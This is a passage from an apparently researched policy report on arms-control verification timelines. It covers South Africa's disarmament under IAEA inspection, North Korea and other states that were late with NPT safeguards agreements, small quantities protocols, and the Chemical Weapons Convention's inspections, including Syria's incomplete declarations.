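South Africa decided to give up its nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the sequence of events. The government had completed six nuclear devices by November 1989, when it stopped the programme with a seventh unfinished. In February 1990 the president ordered the devices dismantled in preparation for joining the treaty. South Africa joined on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September, the day it was signed. The government sent its initial report on 30 October, the last day allowed.

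South Africa's experience with safeguards must have helped, since its delegates had sat on the committee that wrote the model agreement and inspectors already visited its power station and research reactor under older agreements. Once the weapons were gone, the government also had a reason to hurry and no obvious reason to delay.

Even the ten weeks between accession and the start of its safeguards agreement gave South Africa time to finish clearing away its weapons programme. Waldo Stumpf of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation says the government had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined. According to the IAEA, however, the last of the weapons uranium returned to the corporation on 6 September, eight weeks after accession and ten days before the agreement took effect. By then, workers had also decontaminated the weapons factory. South Africa listed the uranium in its initial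 report but did not mention the bombs it came from.

Many governments suspected that South Africa had not disclosed everything. In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, asked Blix to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors check that an inventory is correct by confirming that the listed material exists and matches its description, but checking that it is complete means looking for material that is not on the list. South Africa, which two decades earlier had proposed limiting inspectors to material that states reported, agreed to let them look beyond it.

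The investigation, which the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes, centred on two enrichment plants. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that powers reactors and bombs. Enrichment concentrates it in a small product and leaves a large quantity of depleted uranium. The uranium-235 in the product and the leftovers should add up to the amount that went in. An invented plant shows why this is difficult to check years later:

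| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711 |
| Highly enriched product | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Depleted uranium left over | 99,600 | 0.33% | 329 |
| Apparently missing | 0 | | 22 |

The apparently missing 22 kg is close to the IAEA's significant quantity, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. But if the depleted uranium contains 0.352 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.33, nothing is missing. South Africa's pilot plant had this problem. Its managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. The team found apparent discrepancies at both plants and thought that poor accounting might explain them.

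The team therefore compared the balances with operating logs, transfers between plants and electricity use, which rises when an enrichment plant runs harder. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Former inspectors told PNNL that they reconstructed fifteen years of operation with hand calculators and had outside laboratories, including the FBI's, date samples of the documents to check that they were not recent forgeries.

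Inspectors also visited places that South Africa had not listed, including an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, and took environmental samples there. In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. Member states still stressed the need for "full disclosure" in a General Conference resolution that month.

### After the disclosure

President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, and some of South Africa's earlier explanations now looked very incomplete. South Africa had told the 1992 team that it once planned a research reactor near Mossel Bay. The IAEA learned that the planned reactor might also have produced plutonium and tritium for weapons. At Vastrap, the team had seen a storage building and a concrete ramp and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it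 had sunk two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s.

The investigation now covered weapons as well as nuclear material. Two inspectors already in the country visited the main weapons sites the next day. With the help of nuclear weapons experts, the IAEA compared surviving bomb parts with the assembly logs and audited the highly enriched uranium that had passed between the corporation and the weapons factory. In July inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. South Africa promised access to any place at any time, but it had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents in the week before de Klerk's speech, so the inspectors could check only what was left.

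By September 1993, further work on the operating records had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the reduction partly to weapons uranium that South Africa had not previously reported. The IAEA's audit instead suggests that South Africa had concealed the history of its uranium but none of the material, since the audit found that all the weapons uranium had been returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

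It is hard to judge how close the inspectors had come to discovering the weapons programme. One of them told PNNL that there was far too much highly enriched uranium for the research reactor alone, and that the IAEA would have had to point to a weapons programme if de Klerk had not. The 1992 report contains no such suspicion. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA did not include South Africa in its broader conclusion, the finding that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, until its statement for 2010.

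### What North Korea's delay cost

If North Korea's agreement had entered into force in June 1987, inspectors would have found a reactor about a year old and a reprocessing plant barely begun. They could have counted the fuel going in and out of the reactor. The dispute of 1992 to 1994 was largely about what the reactor had produced without inspections, and by 1994 the IAEA was still trying to establish whether it held its first load of fuel. Inspectors present since 1987 would have known most of the answer. Brookings goes further and argues that the years of indifference allowed the programme to grow into full-scale plutonium production.

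A safeguards agreement would not have stopped that production. The NPT allows a member to separate plutonium under inspection, so North Korea could have built up a declared stock and then left the treaty at three months' notice. American officials understood this by 1991, when Washington began seeking a ban on reprocessing in both Koreas. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided in 1994 that it could accept some doubt about the plutonium North Korea had already made, but not more production, even under safeguards.

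Inspectors would also have asked fewer questions in 1987. Iraq's agreement entered into force on 29 February 1972, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2024). That was one day before the treaty's deadline, but Iraq still ran a secret programme alongside its inspected plants. The former inspectors interviewed by PNNL say the Agency learned to search for undeclared material in the 1990s. Yongbyon's buildings were too large to hide, but inspectors in 1987 might have accepted North Korea's account of what happened inside them.

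There is also good evidence that North Korea wanted a bomb long before it joined. In 1964 Kim Il Sung asked China to share its nuclear secrets, and China refused. South Africa, by contrast, had decided to disarm before it approached the IAEA. The Nautilus Institute's *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament* calls South Africa the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then disarmed completely. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show the effect of speed alone, because South Africa had given up its weapons and also moved faster.

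North Korea's intentions, however, may not have been fixed. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* accepts that the country had a weapons programme and hid plutonium, but criticises Washington for preferring coercion to cooperation. If a good enough offer could have changed North Korea's mind, an early one would have had less to undo. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal eleven months after its agreement took effect. If the same quarrel had broken out in 1988, North Korea would have had one working reactor, an unfinished reprocessing plant and probably little or no separated plutonium.

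## States that stayed without an agreement for decades

When North Korea missed its June 1987 deadline for bringing a safeguards agreement into force, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea were also overdue. Equatorial Guinea had joined the NPT in November 1984 and Guinea in April 1985. Neither had a nuclear programme, and both went without an agreement for far longer than North Korea did. Guinea's agreement entered into force in 2026, and Equatorial Guinea had apparently still not brought one into force by the middle of that year. Most of the other states that were late by decades also had no reactor and little or no nuclear material.

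### The count since 2000

In 2000, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, its review conference counted 51 members without the agreement that Article III requires. The 2010 conference counted 18. The number then fell slowly for a decade and faster after 2020.

| Date | NPT members without an agreement in force |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 51 |
| 2010 | 18 |
| September 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 8 |
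| End of 2022 | 5 |
| End of 2023 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 3 |
| End of 2025 | 3 |
| Mid-2026 | 1 (by subtraction) |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* lists four states still without an agreement at the end of that year: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and Timor-Leste. São Tomé and Príncipe had left the list during 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Timor-Leste left it in 2024. The other three were still on it at the end of 2025, if the Egyptian news site El Balad correctly reported the IAEA's latest figure in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

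Somalia's agreement entered into force on 10 April 2026, according to the IAEA's legal office. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, congratulates both Guinea and Somalia on bringing agreements into force that year, which leaves Equatorial Guinea still without an agreement in force. The IAEA's figures are consistent with two new agreements. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, and *Viewpoint*, a July 2026 article by Madden, an IAEA evaluator, gives 192.

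Equatorial Guinea may have finished since then, but there is little sign of it. In October 2026 its UN ambassador met the head of the IAEA's New York office to discuss how the country might join the Agency, according to Guinea Ecuatorial Press' *Guinea Ecuatorial aboga por el desarme global* (2026). IAEA membership and safeguards agreements are separate, so the meeting does not show whether the country has finished.

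Published counts differ by one or two, mostly because people disagree about which states to include:

- **Palestine** joined the NPT in 2015, but many governments did not recognise it as a state. The IAEA counts the documents that states have deposited, which puts Palestine on the list. Until its agreement took effect, including it added one to the number overdue. By the end of 2023 the IAEA listed it among the states with an agreement in force, so the difference has gone.
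- **South Sudan** has never joined the NPT and so has no deadline to miss. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* looks at all states without nuclear weapons, whatever treaties they belong to. With South Sudan included, it counts four states without an agreement at the end of 2024, where the IAEA counts three.
- **North Korea** counts as having an agreement, although no inspector has been there since 2009. Without it, the figures do not add up. UNODA's 188 parties with agreements and the three without make 191, the treaty's full membership.

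The date of an agreement can be uncertain. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) dates Albania's to March 1988, while the Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives November 2002. Albania accepted comprehensive safeguards before it joined the NPT in 1990, but it was not until 2002 that an exchange of letters confirmed that the old agreement also satisfied the treaty. Albania was more than ten years late only if the 2002 date is used.

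### Fifty-four years late

The last three states can be compared by assuming that each had opened negotiations on the last day allowed:

| | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | In force | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 10 April 2026 | 54 years |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1 November 1984 | 1 May 1986 | Not by mid-2026 | More than 40 years |
| Guinea | 29 April 1985 | 29 October 1986 | First half of 2026 | More than 39 years |

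These are extreme cases, but delays of several years were common. Afghanistan ratified the treaty before it entered into force but had no agreement until 1978, about six years after the deadline. Angola and Andorra joined in 1996 and brought their agreements into force in 2010, more than twelve years late.

### Why they took so long

Governments seldom explain why they have not concluded a safeguards agreement. The obvious reason is that a state with no nuclear material gains very little from one. It doesn't need the inspectors or want the trade that an agreement brings, and a foreign ministry with a small legal staff will have more pressing treaties to deal with.

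The agreement also creates work, because even a state with almost nothing to declare needs a national authority that can account for nuclear material and report on it to the IAEA. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA said that some states had still not set up the accounting system their agreements require, and that some national authorities lacked the legal powers, money or technical skills for the job. States that had not concluded agreements were unlikely to be better prepared.

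States can also be slow to bring an agreement into force after signing it. Timor-Leste signed in 2009 and Guinea in 2011, and each took about fifteen more years to bring its agreement into force. In 1986, only weeks after Equatorial Guinea's deadline, the Board approved an agreement that the country did not sign. Because the standard documents had since changed, the Board had to approve a new one almost forty years later, when it also approved Somalia's.

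Somalia has the best excuse, since its central government collapsed in 1991 and the country had no effective one for many years afterwards. But the deadline had passed nineteen years before the collapse. The cabinet approved the safeguards agreement on 5 March 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Somali Cabinet Approves Major Diplomatic Agreements and IAEA Nuclear Safeguards*). Somalia signed it on 23 March, and it took effect eighteen days later, about five weeks after the cabinet's approval. This speed suggests that little work was left once the government wanted to do it.

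The change probably came because Somalia now wanted something from the Agency. It became an IAEA member in September 2024, and Dawan Africa's *Somalia joins International Atomic Energy Agency* quotes the country's petroleum minister on promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The IAEA admitted Somalia although its safeguards agreement was then 52 years overdue, so the agreement was not a condition of admission either. With no penalty for delay and no reward for signing, it is not very surprising that an empty agreement remained a low priority.

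### What the IAEA did about it

The Agency has relied on persuasion and practical help. In 2000 its General Conference proposed a plan of action, which the staff have updated since. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists the plan's main elements. The Director General was to press harder for agreements, especially with states that had substantial nuclear activities. The Agency and its members were to supply legal and technical knowledge to states that lacked it, and to coordinate their efforts. States with no nuclear activities were therefore not the first priority, which was sensible but did not speed up their agreements.

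In the year to June 2025, this work consisted of a visit to Sierra Leone, events that an outside partner held for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands, and meetings with diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna. A separate programme, COMPASS, began in 2020 and trains the national authorities that run safeguards. Its two-year pilot phase included 96 visits, courses and similar activities in seven countries.

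It is unclear whether the plan worked. In 2000, thirty years into the treaty, 51 states had no agreement. That number fell by 33 in the plan's first ten years, but by only eight in the 2010s, when the plan was still running. Many of the states on the list in 2000 had joined the treaty in the 1990s and might soon have concluded agreements without any prompting. The states left in 2010 were presumably the hardest to get agreements from.

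Results in individual countries are similarly mixed. Guinea took part in one of the 2024–25 events and had its agreement in force by June 2026, but it had signed the text long before. Sierra Leone had already updated its safeguards documents when the Agency visited. The Solomon Islands also took part in an event but had apparently not updated theirs by the end of 2025. Legal help can probably shorten the last stage for a government that has decided to act, but there is less evidence that it persuades a government to act.

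### Small quantities protocols

The IAEA had tried since the 1970s to make safeguards agreements easier for states with hardly any nuclear material. In 1974 it standardised the small quantities protocol, a short addition that suspends most of an agreement's detailed procedures.

To qualify for the original version, a state had to have no nuclear material in a nuclear facility, such as a reactor or a fuel plant. Its total stocks also had to stay below the limits in paragraph 37 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153:

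| Material | Limit |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium together | 1 kg, by a weighted count |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% uranium-235 | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The weighting makes low-enriched uranium count for much less than plutonium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment. Below 20 per cent, the count is:

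weight × 5 × (enrichment)²

For ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, this is 5 × 0.04² = 0.008 kg for each kilogram, so a state could hold up to 125 kg of it. For plutonium, the limit is 1 kg by weight, an eighth of a significant quantity.

A stock of natural uranium just under the 10-tonne limit could still yield more than a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. In the invented enrichment plant used earlier to explain South Africa's accounts, 100 tonnes of natural uranium yielded 400 kg of weapons-grade product. At the same rate, 10 tonnes would yield 40 kg, containing 36 kg of uranium-235, compared with the significant quantity of 25 kg. A state would still need a working enrichment plant, which is much harder to obtain than the uranium.

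A state with the original protocol still promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. But it did not have to send the initial report or provide early design information about a new plant, and the IAEA could not send inspectors. The state judged for itself whether it was below the limits, and the IAEA had no right to check.

In 2005 the Board concluded that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility cannot use it. The revised text also restores the duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to make ad hoc and special inspections. Ad hoc inspections can check the initial report. A small state still avoids most of the routine paperwork.

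The Board could not change the protocols already in force. It authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each government, so every state had to agree separately to the new terms. At the end of 2022, seventeen years later, 22 states still had the old version, and a year after that 21 did.

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion on whether the nuclear material in each state has stayed in peaceful use. In its statement for 2023, it announced that it would stop drawing conclusions for states still on the original protocol, because it had too little information without an initial report or inspections. This was the only step it could take on its own. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, and it gives the original protocol as the reason for the other 15.

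Six states gave up the old text in 2024. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone amended their protocols, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia rescinded theirs. El Balad reports that Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Zambia amended their protocols in 2025, leaving 11 states with the old text. Removing these ten states from the IAEA's 2023 list also leaves 11: Barbados, Bhutan, Dominica, Guyana, Kiribati, Myanmar, Nepal, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen.

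Ten changes in two years, after a net change of one in 2023, suggest that the refusal had some effect. The IAEA gave up nothing by refusing and needed nobody's consent. Not every change is evidence of that effect, though. Saudi Arabia was building a research reactor and would have had to leave the old arrangement before loading fuel anyway. The Director General had also been asking states to change for years, and some of these governments may have started the process before the announcement.

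Some states that concluded their agreements promptly ended up with weaker safeguards than some that were decades late. Nepal's agreement dates from 1972, a few months after its deadline, and includes the original protocol. Somalia concluded its agreement 54 years late, with the revised protocol and an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access. At the end of 2025, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about either country. By the following summer, its inspectors had much broader rights in Somalia than in Nepal.

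### Harmless paperwork or a blind spot?

Most of these delays probably did no harm. Nobody has found a secret weapons programme in Guinea, Somalia or Equatorial Guinea, and it is hard to imagine one there without foreign equipment and expertise. The treaty bans nuclear supplies to these countries without safeguards. Exporters with comprehensive agreements must also report nuclear shipments to the IAEA, so the Agency would usually learn of an import from the exporting country. The Agency has few inspectors, and sending them to confirm that a country has no nuclear material would leave them less time to inspect places like enrichment plants.

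The claim that a state has "no nuclear material" comes from the state itself, and the IAEA does not treat it as a finding. In its annual statement, the agency says only that it could draw no conclusion about states without an agreement. The supply rule also does not stop a country from mining its own uranium or a seller from ignoring the rule.

Myanmar is a more serious example than the African cases. In 2010 Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, studied photographs and documents from an army defector and concluded that the country was trying to develop nuclear weapons technology. Other analysts doubted it. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but the Agency had no right to carry one out because Myanmar had the original small quantities protocol. Kelley's conclusion may well have been wrong, but the protocol left Myanmar with no routine way to show that, which is a disadvantage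 for an innocent government as well as for everyone else.

A country that had nothing to inspect when it joined can acquire something later. In May 2026 Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, signed a cooperation memorandum with Equatorial Guinea, according to Interfax's *"Росатом" и Экваториальная Гвинея подписали меморандум о сотрудничестве в мирном атоме*. The memorandum provides for working groups to assess possible nuclear power projects and other uses of nuclear technology. A reactor is still a long way off, and Russia could not lawfully supply one before safeguards were in place. That requirement may finally give Equatorial Guinea a practical reason to complete its safeguards agreement, but it is easier to have an agreement ready than to start negotiating one when the equipment is on order.

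The individual delays seem mostly harmless, but the habit of tolerating them did harm. In the summer of 1987, a list of overdue states would have included Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and North Korea, which had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty within fourteen months of one another. Of the three, only North Korea had a plutonium-producing reactor in operation. Because dozens of governments were late for mundane reasons, lateness was a weak warning sign, and the IAEA had no inspectors in the countries with nothing to inspect who could distinguish them from North Korea.

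## The Chemical Weapons Convention and other treaties with inspection deadlines

Equatorial Guinea and Guinea were also late under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 1998 both were among the 34 members that had not sent the declaration due soon after joining, according to the OPCW's *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998). But the Convention's inspection rules had bound both countries since the day it took effect for them, because the rules are part of the treaty and neither country had to negotiate a separate inspection agreement.

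The Convention bans chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty's Verification Annex, which runs to more than eighty pages in the OPCW's edition. A state that ratifies the treaty also accepts the annex, so no further agreement is needed before inspectors can come.

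### From joining to the first inspection

The Convention takes effect for a new member 30 days after the state deposits its instrument of ratification or accession. The member then has another 30 days to make its declarations, even if it has nothing to report. The OPCW's *Article III* lists what the declarations must cover. A state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, where they are and how many it has. It must also report any factory that has made them since 1 January 1946, any laboratory built mainly to develop them, and any weapons it has received from other countries or passed on to them. It may leave out weapons it buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

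Suppose that Norland joins the Chemical Weapons Convention on 1 March 2027, the same day as the NPT, and has a disused factory that once made mustard gas:

| Step | Deadline | Date for Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Convention takes effect | 30 days after deposit | 31 March 2027 |
| Declarations | 30 days after the Convention takes effect | 30 April 2027 |
| First inspection of the old factory | 90 to 120 days after it takes effect | 29 June to 29 July 2027 |
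| Facility agreement for the factory | 180 days after it takes effect | 27 September 2027 |

Under the NPT, Norland's safeguards agreement need not be in force until September 2028.

A facility agreement sets out the detailed procedures for inspecting one site. Part III of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, calls for a first inspection "promptly" after the state declares the facility, with at least 72 hours' notice. One purpose of that visit is to work on the facility agreement, so the state has to admit inspectors before the agreement exists.

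The annex also covers what happens if the two sides fail to agree. At some industrial plants without a facility agreement, inspectors who want to see other parts of the site use a standard procedure called managed access. The state may cover sensitive equipment or papers but must still help answer the inspectors' questions. The rule is stricter when a state wants to convert a former weapons factory to civilian use. If the state and the OPCW's Executive Council cannot agree on how to verify the conversion, inspectors and their instruments monitor it continuously. A state that wants a new plant for the most dangerous chemicals must conclude the agreement before the plant opens. In both cases delay inconveniences the state, whereas under the NPT delay keeps inspectors out.

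Most of the sites that members declare belong to the ordinary chemical industry, and the rules for them depend on the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas. Each member may hold at most one tonne of these in total for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks but which can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and normally stay no more than 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give 120 hours' notice and stay no more than 24 hours, and a facility agreement is needed only if the state asks for one.

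The annex also caps the number of inspections each year at Schedule 3 plants and other chemical factories. If a state has declared *n* such sites, the cap is the lower of 20 and:

3 + 0.05 × *n*

A country with 40 sites can therefore receive at most five of these inspections a year, and the cap stops rising at 340 sites. The number *n* comes from the state's own declaration, so a state that leaves out factories may also lower its cap.

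### The first declarations

Most of the original members missed the 30-day deadline. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) and the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000) give these figures:

| Date | Members | Had declared | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after entry into force | 87 | 31 | 56 |
| End of 1997 | 105 | 73 | 32 |
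| End of 1998 | 121 | 86 | 35 |
| End of 1999 | 128 | 94 | 34 |

The number of missing declarations hardly changed after 1997, partly because new members kept joining and many of them were late too. Only three of the eight declarations that arrived in 1999 were on time. All of the 34 states on the November 1998 list were overdue except Burundi, which had a day left. Many were small or poor countries with little chemical industry. Iran was an exception. Its declaration was ten months late by then, and by the end of 1999 it had declared that it could make chemical weapons or had once been able to.

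The OPCW responded much as the IAEA had. Its Executive Council repeatedly expressed concern and in June 1998 asked for the list of late states. OPCW staff trained national officials and helped them fill in the forms. In 1999 the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, told the Council to monitor the problem closely and consider recommendations. The share of members without a declaration fell from about a third at the end of 1998 to about a quarter a year later, which the OPCW called "far from satisfactory". It had not suspended any member's rights for being late.

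OPCW teams began inspections in June 1997, only about a month after the treaty entered into force, and completed 125 in 22 countries by the end of the year. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, expected about 250 more in 1998. Inspectors visited all 34 declared weapons factories within the time limit. By the end of 1997 the Council had approved only two facility agreements, and inspectors had already visited 78 facilities that still lacked one.

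The 1971 model safeguards agreement also lets inspectors start before the details are settled, but only once a state's agreement is in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this as soon as a state becomes a member.

### The missing American factories

The United States declared its chemical weapons on 29 May 1997, the last day allowed, but did not declare its civilian chemical industry until 2000. At the end of 1999 it was the only member with a sizeable chemical industry that had not done so. The treaty had bound the United States throughout, but the government needed information from private companies and had no legal means of collecting all of it. Congress did not pass the law obliging companies to report to the government until October 1998.

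In 1999 inspectors spent about 70 per cent of their time in the United States, watching workers destroy chemical weapons. But the United States had not declared any industrial plants, so inspectors made their routine industry visits in other countries. China, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had 71 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection. In 1997 the United States had asked for and received other members' declarations, while admitting that it had not fully met the declaration requirements itself.

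Declarations that did arrive were often incomplete. The OPCW had budgeted for 950 Schedule 2 sites, 1,500 Schedule 3 sites and 15,000 other chemical plants, but by the end of 1997 members had declared only 265, 394 and 3,589. Some governments blamed the shortfall on missing and incomplete declarations. Others suspected that members had overlooked factories that use the listed chemicals but do not make them.

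The OPCW could check members' trade declarations against each other because both the exporting and the importing country have to report a shipment. Members declared 950 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals for 1998. Only one of the two countries had reported the transfer in 77 per cent of cases, and the amounts differed significantly in another 12 per cent. Some countries attributed the mismatches to different reporting criteria or a lack of national laws, so this is weak evidence of deliberate concealment. But the mismatches do show that declarations submitted on time can be unreliable.

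### Syria in 2013

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia had proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria announced that it would apply the Convention provisionally, meaning it would carry out the treaty before it legally took effect for Syria.

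On 27 September the Executive Council gave Syria a shorter timetable than the Convention sets, and the UN Security Council made it binding the same day.

| Step | Ordinary timetable | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Convention applies | 14 October 2013 | 14 September, provisionally |
| Inspectors arrive | After the declaration | 1 October |
| Declaration due | 13 November | 27 October |
| First inspection of weapons factories | 12 January to 11 February 2014 | By 27 October |

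Inspectors were therefore in Damascus seventeen days after Syria joined and almost two weeks before the treaty would normally have bound it. Syria sent its formal declaration a few days early. By 27 October inspectors had visited all the declared sites except two, which the civil war made too dangerous to reach. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

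The Convention made this speed possible, since nobody had to negotiate the inspectors' basic rights. The threat of force and Russia's support probably explain why Syria agreed to the shorter timetable. A country under less pressure would have had little reason to accept it, and the OPCW could hardly have imposed it without the Security Council.

The September decision also gave inspectors wider access than usual. They could visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the OPCW's Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. This was a good opportunity to find undeclared weapons if other governments knew which sites to name.

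### Thirteen years of corrections

Even with this access, the inspectors did not get a full account of Syria's chemical weapons. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the OPCW has reported 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014. Seven have been settled, and the other 19 may involve substantial quantities of chemical agents and munitions. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW had reason to believe there were another 100 sites.

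Government forces also kept using chemical weapons after Syria joined. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had imposed this penalty on a member. Two years later the OPCW still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

The main change came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW has had a continuous presence in Syria since November 2025. In May 2026 its experts, with help from the new government, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative to the organisation said there were more than 70, as well as ingredients for sarin. In June Syria added a production plant, two storage sites and the hidden munitions to its declaration. It regained its voting rights on 9 July.

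In August, Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction there since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The bombs were empty, so this removed no sarin or other chemical agent. In late November, OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior said a team had found more suspected weapons equipment earlier that month (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

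Syria's current government has good reasons to cooperate. It wants closer ties with the West, and the hidden weapons belonged to its enemies. It has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and allowed visits to places inspectors could not enter before. But land mines, ruined buildings and destroyed records still make it difficult to establish what the old programme contained. Thirteen years after Syria joined the convention, the OPCW still does not consider its declaration accurate and complete.

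### How other treaties set the clock

Arms control treaties set their inspection deadlines in two main ways. Some, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, contain the inspection rules. Others give each state a deadline for concluding an agreement with the IAEA.

| Treaty | First declaration | Inspections | Further agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Updated figures within 30 days of entry into force | First round between day 30 and day 90 | No |
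| New START, 2010 | Within 45 days of entry into force | From day 60 | No |
| Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, 2006 | Left to IAEA agreements | IAEA agreements in force within 18 months of the treaty's entry into force | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Within 30 days of entry into force for the state | For states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, one in force within 18 months of the same date | Yes |

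The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. New START limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Both treaties let each side inspect the other, so a government that blocked visits risked losing its own right to inspect. INF inspections began on 1 July 1988, a month after the treaty entered into force. But the Soviet Union had not listed the SS-23 missiles it had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and these came to light only in 1990.

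An early start does not guarantee that inspections will continue. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The 2017 treaty corrects one flaw in the NPT's timetable. Its eighteen-month deadline runs from the day the treaty takes effect for the state, so a government cannot postpone it by refusing to start negotiations. The Central Asian treaty also sets a fixed deadline, and it requires the Additional Protocol as well as the basic safeguards agreement. Kyrgyzstan still brought its Protocol into force more than a year late, in November 2011. Fixed deadlines make such breaches easier to see, but inspectors still have to wait until the agreement is in force.

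The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but there is no inspectorate to check the complaint. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

### Early access and complete declarations

Treaties that set out their own inspection rules have a good record on early access. If the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable had applied to North Korea's nuclear programme, North Korea's declaration would have been due on 10 February 1986, and inspectors could have reached Yongbyon that spring, at about the time the reactor started up. Instead, they had to wait until 1992.

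This method requires a longer negotiation before any state can join. Governments had to agree on the whole Verification Annex before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the treaty then took more than four years to enter into force, compared with twenty months for the NPT. Strict rules might also deter the states that most need inspecting, and North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But 193 states have, two more than belong to the NPT, so the rules do not seem to have kept many states out.

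Rules inside a treaty could also be harder to update, but the Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes. In October 1999, a new paragraph relaxing the notice rule for tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, took effect for every member at once. The IAEA, by contrast, had to ask each state separately to accept the revised small quantities protocol.

A deadline can get inspectors into a country quickly, but it does much less to make the country's declaration complete. Although inspectors arrived in Syria within weeks and had unusually wide access, the government still hid part of its chemical weapons programme. The early visits led to the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Finding the rest of the programme depended on outside information and, in the end, on a new government that wanted to help.

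The Convention provides a way to look for undeclared weapons. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. The inspected state can use managed access to protect secrets, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. These formal rules are stronger than those for the IAEA's special inspections, which require the state's agreement or a decision by the Board. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria.

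## The Additional Protocol: inspecting what was not declared

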